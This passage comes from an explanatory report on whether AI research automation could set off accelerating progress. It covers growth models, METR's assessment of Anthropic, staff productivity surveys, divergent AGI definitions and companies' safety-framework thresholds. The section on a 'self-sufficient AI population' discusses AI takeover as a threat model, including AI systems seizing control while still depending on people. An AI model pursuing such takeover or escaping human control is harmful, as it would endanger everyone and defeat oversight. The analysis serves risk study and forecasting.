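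| *R* | Shortest doubling time with a one-month cycle | With a three-month cycle | With a six-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 14 months | 3.6 years | 7 years |
| 1.1 | 7 months | 22 months | 3.6 years |
| 1.5 | under 2 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |

Growth could be much slower than this, because the limit applies only when research moves so fast that the wait for the next model is the main delay. Suppose a laboratory's research gets harder at a rate that, without feedback, would halve its productivity every eight months. With a three-month cycle and an *R* of 1.5, Burtsev's equation gives a doubling time of nearly two years instead of five months. With an *R* of 1.05, the doubling time is about 17 years.

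The acceleration could therefore start without anyone noticing. Just above the threshold, the advantage in that example grows by only about 4 percent a year. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of ordinary progress in software efficiency that range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and that uncertainty would hide such a small effect.

Even a weak feedback loop can make a large difference later. Burtsev simulates how long AI takes to reach two milestones, broad competence and a much higher level of ability. Without feedback, AI reaches them after 24 and 96 years. In a scenario where *R* rises only modestly above 1 and falls back below it before the first milestone, AI reaches them after about 13 and 25 years. In the scenario with the strongest feedback, AI reaches the first after 4.5 years and the second less than six months later.

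Burtsev chose these inputs to illustrate different patterns, so the dates aren't forecasts. But in every scenario, feedback shortens the time between the milestones by a larger proportion than the time to the first milestone. Feedback could therefore have a modest effect on when human-level AI arrives and a much larger effect on the pace of what follows.

### When a speed-up runs out

An acceleration can also be obvious at first and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, which end when AI has improved some parts of the process so much that the other parts limit the overall speed.

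For example, a company might take six months to develop a model, spending four months on programming and small experiments and then two on final training and testing. If each new model halves the time needed for the first part but can't shorten the second, successive cycles take 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25 months. The first improvement cuts the cycle by a third, but the fourth cuts it by only a tenth, and the cycle can never take less than two months. Someone who saw only the first few cycles could easily mistake this temporary speedup for the start of an explosion.

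The company would then have a strong reason to work on faster training, which might set off another spurt. Over ten years, a series of spurts could add up to an enormous change, even with pauses in between.

### A tenfold pace within 18 months

Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They use the growth equation with the average values from Ho and Whitfill's three fields, a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01:

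1. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long.
2. A tenfold pace takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress takes to double training efficiency.
4. The nine doublings take about 17 months in total.

The estimate assumes that AI does all the research, that the returns stay at their historical level and that no other bottleneck appears. It also treats each doubling of efficiency as a doubling of the effective number of researchers.

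Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a *λ* of 1.40 is unrealistic. With a *λ* of 0.8 and the same *r*, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 2.4 years. The value of *r* matters more than the value of *λ*. The next table uses a *λ* of 0.8 and keeps the 4.5-month first doubling.

| *r* | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7 years |
| 1.2 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2 years |
| 1.9 | 1.5 years |

If *r* is 1 or less, the pace never increases in this model. All of these values except 1.1 are within or near the range of central estimates for AI research, so even someone who accepts the model should be unsure whether the speed-up would take 18 months or several years.

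The length of a training run is a more serious problem. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, so roughly six doublings at that pace would have to happen during a three-month training run. That might be possible if most improvements could be added to existing models or made them cheaper to run. If each doubling needed a new model trained from scratch, the pace would level off long before it increased tenfold.

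A shortage of computing power could prevent the acceleration entirely. Chan and colleagues' average values give an *r* of about 1.4, but with an elasticity of exactly 1 and a labour share of 55 percent, *r* falls to about 0.76 and growth on fixed hardware fades. Training data could also limit the acceleration. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's pace beyond 2028, although models can produce some of their own data in fields such as programming, where a computer can check the results.

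The estimate may be too cautious in starting from today's pace. A company that had just automated all its research might be able to run millions of artificial researchers. If they had enough computing power, progress could jump on the first day and accelerate from there.

A still faster forecast extrapolates from recent experience. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was already speeding up the company's research (see "How far AI research is automated now"). Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But the acceleration can compound through feedback only to the extent that AI is causing it. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably also gave its more productive researchers more computing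 power. Allowing for that cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80 percent to less than half.

The higher elasticity estimate, the steep gains from automating the last human tasks, and the large workforce a company could run as soon as it had automated its research most strongly favour an abrupt change. Full-size experiments, long training runs and slow growth near the threshold favour a gradual one. A tenfold speed-up over a few years is consistent with much of this evidence if *r* is above 1 and computing power isn't a severe bottleneck. A similar speed-up within weeks would require either a huge jump when research is automated or improvements that take effect without long training runs.

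## How far AI research is automated now

AI companies report how much of their research work AI does, how much more each employee gets done, and how fast their models improve. People often mistake one of these measures for another. A company can hand most of its programming to AI while its models improve only slightly faster than before, and models can improve faster for reasons other than AI doing research.

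### How much of the work AI does

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much work people still do. If an engineer describes a change, reads the result and sends it back twice, the final version still counts as AI-written. A better measure is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which at Anthropic rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Chan and colleagues take this figure from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Favaro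 and Wright published at Anthropic in September. In an earlier Anthropic survey, most employees said they could fully delegate between 0 and 20 percent of their work to AI.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. AI handled the other 12 percent or so alone. That share is lower than Anthropic's, but the two aren't directly comparable because Google counted code changes and Anthropic counted research and development work.

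No company has crossed the research-automation threshold. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in autumn 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

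### Running experiments and choosing them

AI is much closer to human level at carrying out research than at deciding what to research. In the code-speeding test, Claude far outperformed a skilled researcher. Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was 0 percent if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent if it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 an hour.

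At that price, AI was past the economic threshold for this task. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which removed much of the need for judgement. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly with records of real research sessions from early 2026. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The step from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was judged better 51 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

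These percentages come only from cases where the person's choice had room for improvement, so they don't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also tried 127 moments at which the person had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If all research decisions were like one of these two groups, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second, the first group would have to make up more than about two-thirds of decisions for it to win more often than it lost. A skilled researcher presumably makes such improvable choices less often than that.

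The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more informative because both models faced the same cases. It suggests that AI is getting better at small decisions within a project. The test doesn't cover larger decisions, such as which project to start or when to abandon one, and Anthropic says people still have the advantage in those.

### How much faster people work

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the code is also for work that nobody would have done otherwise. In the earlier staff survey, such tasks made up 27 percent of the work employees did with Claude. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer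 in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, but without Claude the company would probably have left the errors unfixed, so using Claude did not save four years of work.

Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. In the earlier survey, employees had reported a gain of 50 percent. Anthropic thinks the true figure in March was somewhat below four, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

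METR's first controlled trial, published in July 2025, is the best-known evidence that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. They took 19 percent longer on those tasks but afterwards believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their estimated fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold.

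METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions new data on developer speed. Developers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 percent less, though neither result ruled out zero effect. The experiment had also become hard to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. They stayed away or held back the tasks on which AI would help most, so the measured gain was probably too small.

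The trials don't rule out a large gain at Anthropic, because the developers used 2025 models and worked on software they already knew well. They are better evidence about surveys than about today's AI. METR (2026) criticized a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that automated research posed very little risk. METR said that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation.

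Cotra writes that Anthropic employees now informally report even larger gains, of about 12 times, from the company's internal models. Nobody has published a controlled trial of models this capable on AI research itself.

### How fast the models improve

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives the main results:

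| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR suggests that the lower figure for all developers might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

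METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It is much less certain of its guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and Tadepalli's adjustment for research computing lowers that share to less than half. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment for the work, but it acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

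Anthropic's own statements were more cautious. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic did think its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one indicator in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

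The speed-up surprised even people who expected rapid progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that by November was below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

The shape of the acceleration matters too, because a single jump would suggest that Anthropic found one very good method or trained one unusually large model, whereas a feedback loop would produce a lasting change of slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the data fit a jump with the Mythos models followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. With so few models since October 2025, it's hard to tell this apart from a steady doubling, but growth is faster than before in both cases.

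AI progress also sped up earlier, before coding agents were doing much of the research work. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts at almost the same time, so the recent acceleration comes on top of the earlier one. But the earlier acceleration shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace by itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the earlier acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. The fourth measure, a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

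Google DeepMind's October report, however, found no significant speed-up in the company's own progress, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. Then, in a November 29 interview, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). By this he meant AI helping to build its successors, which is a much weaker condition than self-sustaining acceleration.

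The two statements are compatible. Suppose ideas get harder to find, which slows a laboratory by 20 percent a year, but AI makes its research 25 percent more productive. Progress then stays as fast as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and AI is responsible for a fifth of it. Kavukcuoglu could also have been describing changes since the October report. He gave no figures that would let readers tell which explanation is right, and an interview is weaker evidence than an index the company tracks over time.

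### Why AI can write most of the code and change the pace so little

The effect of AI on progress gets smaller at each step from writing code to releasing a better model. Suppose programming takes up 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times as fast. Even if AI writes all the code, work that used to take 100 hours still takes 68, so the researcher is about 1.5 times as productive.

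The other 60 hours may also grow. Anthropic found that reviewing code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. People also ask for more low-value code when code is so easy to produce. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code.

A more productive researcher also needs computing power for experiments. In a simple model that Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour productivity. Better software is in turn only one source of better models, and growth in training computing power is the other. If software supplies a share *q* of the growth in capability and training computing power keeps growing as before, then

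pace of AI progress = (1 − *q*) + *q* × √(gain in labour productivity)

| Gain in labour productivity | Pace of software progress | Pace of AI progress if *q* is 1/2 | If *q* is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 1.15 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times | 2.3 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

The researcher who became 1.5 times as productive therefore speeds up AI progress by only 10 to 15 percent. A laboratory could easily miss a change that small, because benchmark scores are noisy and new models arrive at irregular intervals. So Google's engineers could use AI to write most of their code without visibly changing the company's capability index.

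The table shows only the first effect of a productivity gain. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour productivity has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that doubling Anthropic's overall pace now requires AI to make its researchers about 10 times as productive. The estimate is very uncertain, but it is close to the 12-fold gain that staff report. Cotra compares it to giving each researcher ten days of work for every calendar day, which is worth much more than hiring nine colleagues for each one.

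Researchers disagree widely about how large a productivity gain is needed to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up labour fivefold would be enough. It also quotes Anthropic's view that the gain would have to be about ten times larger than the one the company had observed, or roughly 40-fold. METR's findings fit the lower estimates better. If a 40-fold gain were necessary, Anthropic's progress should not have doubled when even its enthusiastic employees claim only a 12-fold gain. This reasoning fails if Tadepalli is right that extra computing power caused much of the acceleration.

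### How close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself

A doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't establish that AI research has become self-sustaining, because the company was also adding staff and computers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for progress to keep accelerating without those additions, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the actual gain has been around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared.

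At 9 percent per index point, productivity doubles every eight points. To meet the condition, it would have to grow about 15 percent per point, doubling about every five, so the loop is roughly 60 percent as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but they see ample evidence that the gain per point is rising and don't rule out that it will reach the threshold soon. They infer the 9 percent from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and their 15 percent threshold assumes an *r* of 1 and about 4.5 index points for each doubling of software efficiency.

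The reports from engineers are the weakest input, as rough arithmetic with Anthropic's figures shows. On METR's trend, Anthropic's index rises about 29 points a year, or about 18 between the March poll and early November. If staff were right that AI made them 4 times as productive in March and 12 times in November, their productivity tripled, which is about 6 percent per point. If the true March figure was only 2, productivity rose sixfold, or about 10 percent per point, and if it was 1.5, the rise was about 12 percent per point. So the loop is much stronger if staff exaggerated only in March than if they were right both times. All three results fall short of 15 percent, but two exceed the 8 percent that would be enough if *r* were 1.9.

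Research output also depends on experiments, not just on engineers' productivity. If experiments matter as much as labour, a 9 percent rise in labour productivity raises research output by only about 4 percent, which is a good reason to treat 9 percent as too high. However, Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's findings that each index point has recently brought a larger gain than the one before. If so, an average since coding agents appeared understates the current figure.

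Software gains on fixed hardware may also be smaller than past gains, and a benchmark index may rise faster than AI's ability to run a project or a business.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had thought, and as moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. A modest rise in capability seems to have produced a large rise in useful research labour, so that part of the feedback loop is stronger than he expected. He also argues that a doubling of the pace from extra labour rules out the most severe computing bottlenecks, though not ones that appear later. But if Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power at the same time, as Tadepalli thinks, the doubling is a poor test of what extra labour can do alone. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building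 AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is redacted.

### The figures companies would have to publish

Most of the uncertainty comes from figures that AI companies already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues ask for much of the same data:

- **The growth of software efficiency inside each company.** Outside estimates vary widely, and the estimate of *r* changes with them.
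- **How research spending divides** among staff, data, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. This would give AI's share of research effort and help show whether labour can replace experiments.
- **The share of technical advances that AI produced.** Lines of code can't show this, because one good idea may take ten lines.
- **How much slow steps hold up progress,** especially long training runs and tasks that still need people.

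Better surveys would help too. METR recommends larger samples, more detailed answer options and clearer questions. A company could learn more by running its own trial, giving a new internal model to randomly chosen research teams a month before the others and comparing how much the two groups achieve. Waiting would slow the other teams, which matters in a competitive industry, but a company might accept a delay of only a month.

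Anthropic showed METR many of the relevant figures, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and then redacted them. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since competitors would benefit from knowing which methods worked. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to regulators and outside auditors, who could check the figures without publishing them. They write that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify which indicators to report.

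## Whether the thresholds arrive together

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025. But in a survey of executives in four countries, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms. If AI can change research this much while most workplaces stay the same, the research and economic thresholds may be reached years apart, and "human level" may no longer describe a single point.

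### What people have meant by human level

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an employment test, which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do "acceptably" (quoted in Jasmine Sun's essay *agi (disambiguation)*). Human level is then the end of a scale, and AI could be, for example, 40 percent of the way there.

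OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires better performance than Nilsson's standard does, but in fewer jobs. Google DeepMind's definition covers most cognitive tasks and leaves out physical ones. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the company, reserves the term for a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have.

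Small differences in wording can greatly change people's forecasts. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks, but only by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Perhaps respondents asked about occupations pictured a particular surgeon or judge and found it harder to imagine a machine replacing that person. The forecasts predate reasoning models and coding agents, so the dates are outdated, but the 69-year gap is still a good reason to distrust any forecast of "human-level AI" that doesn't give the exact question.

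| Definition | Which tasks | How well | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | The jobs people ordinarily do | Acceptably | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | Better than people | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Most cognitive tasks | At least as well as people | Not stated |
| Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities | As well as people | Not stated |
| 2023 survey, tasks | Every task | Better than workers | Less than workers |
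| 2023 survey, occupations | Every occupation | Better than workers | Less than workers |

Only the survey questions mention cost, and none of the definitions specifies whether AI has to match an average person or an expert.

The time between AI doing most tasks and doing nearly all of them depends on how widely tasks vary. In the lognormal model from "When AI becomes cheaper than a human worker, task by task", with the cost of AI falling by half an order of magnitude a year, AI goes from half of all tasks to 99 percent of them in about 11 months if the standard deviation across tasks is 0.2 orders of magnitude. This takes nearly five years if the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, and about 14 years if it is three. Someone who expects AI to do most work by 2028 and someone who expects it to do nearly all work by 2042 could therefore have the same forecast but define human-level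 AI differently.

A profit threshold is more definite, but it is a poor measure of how much work AI does. Sun cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems could make $100 billion in profits. A company might earn that much from AI that does a modest share of the world's work, and competition might keep every developer's profits low even if AI did nearly all of it.

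### How jaggedness pulled the definitions apart

Toner argues that these differences between definitions of AGI used to be harmless. When AI could do only narrow jobs such as filtering spam, every definition pointed in roughly the same direction. It also seemed possible that AI would advance evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a high school student and then a PhD graduate, and meet all the definitions at about the same time. AI has instead advanced unevenly, and the best systems now meet some definitions but fall far short of others. Toner notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away.

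The December claim was about Claude Opus 4.5, which the policy writer Dean Ball considered basically AGI. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 is a starker example. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same day, reports that the model scored 78 percent on a test built from 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments. That was below the score OpenAI would take as a sign that a model helps its researchers as much as a good engineering assistant would. Brockman's claim and the test result could both be correct, since they rest on different standards.

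Toner's remedy is to stop asking when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects AI to change the world abruptly should name both a milestone and the change it would cause:

- AI that does all AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as people could cause huge and permanent job losses.
- AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else could do without them.
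- AI that is conscious, or matters morally for some other reason, should change how people treat it.

This makes predictions easier to test. Otherwise, a forecaster who says that AGI will transform the economy can always explain a failure by deciding that the AI wasn't really AGI. Holden Karnofsky, who led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, whatever its abilities. That definition is useful for deciding what to worry about, but it can't help explain why the change would happen, because AI counts as transformative only if it causes the change.

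Specifying which milestone is meant also narrows some disagreements. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who reject AGI as a milestone, make an exception for recursive self-improvement.

### An AI population that could survive without people

Cotra proposes a milestone that is hard to weaken by redefining it, a *self-sufficient AI population*. It consists of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them. It is self-sufficient if the AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

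The AI systems would first have to keep the power on, which means using robots to maintain the grid and the buildings that house the chips. They could make some extra copies of themselves by running more efficiently on existing hardware, but those efficiency gains would run out. After that they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centres. Over a longer period they would have to find new sources of energy and materials, and protect themselves from hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

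To become self-sufficient, AI systems would have to do many jobs, but not everything people do. They would have to repair electrical transformers, but not teach children or comfort patients, so they could become self-sufficient before AI automated all human labour. They would still need far more than automated research, because a laboratory staffed entirely by AI would stop working if nobody maintained its power supply.

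Self-sufficiency also depends on what people choose to build. People might keep running power plants themselves even after AI could do it. Cotra thinks this dependence makes the milestone better, because she expects AI developers and chip makers to automate their own operations as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. That may be optimistic for the physical work, since someone has to manufacture each robot. She replies that earlier AI systems will already have automated much of the industry by then.

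In early 2026 Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and that it was more likely than not within ten. She chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would soon shut down too. She warns that AI systems might take control much earlier, while still relying on people for physical work, so self-sufficiency is a poor point at which to start taking precautions.

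### If AI automates its own research first

AI research may be the first kind of work to be fully automated, because it happens mostly on computers, inside companies that adopt new models quickly and can afford expensive AI. The feedback loop could start before or after that point, since Burtsev's threshold isn't tied to any level of capability.

However, an acceleration in AI research might not reach the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for AI to keep accelerating AI research.

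Whether the acceleration spreads depends on how much each gain in software efficiency adds to broad ability. If that amount stays constant, broad ability speeds up along with software. If it shrinks, the software has to speed up by enough to make up for the loss. In symbols, broad capabilities accelerate when

*E* + *S* > 1

where *E* is the percentage rise in the speed of software improvement for each 1 percent rise in efficiency, counting all the feedback. *S* is the percentage change in the effect of efficiency on broad ability, again for each 1 percent rise in efficiency. The narrow acceleration needs only *E* to be above 1. A negative *S* makes the broad condition harder to meet.

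Suppose each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 20 percent. If each doubling also adds 10 percent less to broad ability than the one before, the rate at which broad ability improves still rises by 8 percent per doubling (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). If each doubling adds 30 percent less, that rate falls by 16 percent per doubling (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84). After five doublings in the second case, software efficiency would be improving about 2.5 times as fast as at the start, while broad ability would be improving at less than half its initial rate.

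Cunningham and colleagues think a shortage of data could make the thresholds arrive at different times. Companies can generate endless practice problems for optimising code, but they can't easily generate records of how a good manager handles a dispute. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI might pass human researchers at this kind of problem while staying behind people at ordinary practical work.

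The boundary is unlikely to be sharp. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to cover other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. That would affect the economy, though very unevenly, and progress might eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

There is some evidence that the effect of efficiency hasn't been shrinking. Epoch AI's capability index has risen by roughly the same number of points each time training computing power is multiplied by a given factor, over many orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues infer that *S* is probably close to zero for capabilities as the index measures them. But benchmarks tend to test work that a computer can mark, and even the two models that led the index fell short of an employee's standard on Epoch AI's own work. So the constant gains are weak evidence about the kind of ability an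 employer would pay for.

### If AI takes over ordinary work first

AI could also replace many office workers while its own development still depended on people. This is more likely if research judgement is much harder to learn than the judgement most jobs require. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also make it more likely, because extra AI researchers would add little, while extra AI bookkeepers could still start work at once.

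The economic change would then come without any research feedback, as in Trammell and Korinek's model of automated production.

Higher output would also pay for more computers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI raises income, the income buys computing power for training, and the extra training improves the AI further. The loop can run even if algorithms don't improve. It can run through the whole economy or through one company's revenue, and they consider it self-evident that it already operates inside AI companies.

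In their model, the strengths of the software loop and the income loops add together, and progress keeps accelerating if the total is above 1. Their rough figures for recent models put the software loop at about 0.6. Suppose, for illustration, that the income loops contribute 0.5, because 10 percent more computing power makes a company's AI good enough to earn 5 percent more. Neither would be enough alone, but the total is 1.1, so progress would keep accelerating. This acceleration would depend on buying more hardware, so it would not be self-sustaining in the strict sense, but customers would notice little difference.

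Income loops are slower than software loops because they require building data centres. They also depend on how much of AI's value its developers collect. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which chatbots' benefit to consumers was much larger than the revenue of the firms that sell them. For now, investors pay for most of the hardware because they expect later income, so spending can far exceed what AI earns. Spending could also fall quickly if investors lost confidence.

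The main reason to doubt that the economy will change first is that offices would probably take longer to adopt AI than researchers would, even if AI could do a typical office job before it could do a typical research job. The slow decline in call centre employment suggests that offices adopt AI slowly.

### If the last gaps close together

Automating both AI research and ordinary office work might also depend on the same missing abilities. Cotra thinks AI agents still lag behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. She believes this explains why they fail at open-ended projects that last for months, even though they beat human experts at tasks they can finish in one go.

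Suppose AI can do 95 percent of the tasks in AI research and 90 percent of those in accounting, and all the remaining tasks in both require remembering what happened on a project months earlier. One advance in memory would then let AI do all the tasks in both fields. Because most of the gain from automation comes with the last few tasks, research and accounting would both speed up sharply at about the same time. This is close to the original idea of a single threshold at human level, except that physical work would still have to wait for robots.

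Toner's milestone of AI that is as adaptable as people is relevant here, because at that point displaced workers in many occupations would simultaneously lose the option of moving to new tasks.

The gaps will close at different times if each has its own cause. Better memory, for example, wouldn't supply the permission a drug company needs from a regulator, the dexterity an electrician needs, or the trust a diplomat needs from people who may not want to deal with a machine. If a new model improved by a similar amount at many unrelated kinds of messy work, including kinds its developer had not trained it for, that would be a good sign that the gaps share a cause.

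### How AI companies define the research threshold

The leading AI companies have written versions of the research-automation threshold into their safety policies, which commit the companies to take precautions when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. The exact wording of the threshold therefore affects when the precautions begin.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate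 safeguards. These levels may change, because OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two tests. The first is whether its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The second is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, with automated research plausibly a substantial cause. To meet the second test, the trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

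Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has followed the same pattern. Its 2025 versions had one level for AI that could do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at comparable cost, and another for AI that had substantially sped up progress. The April 2026 version keeps critical levels for machine-learning research and, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, merges that area with the risk of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

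| Company | Test based on replacing researchers | Test based on the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
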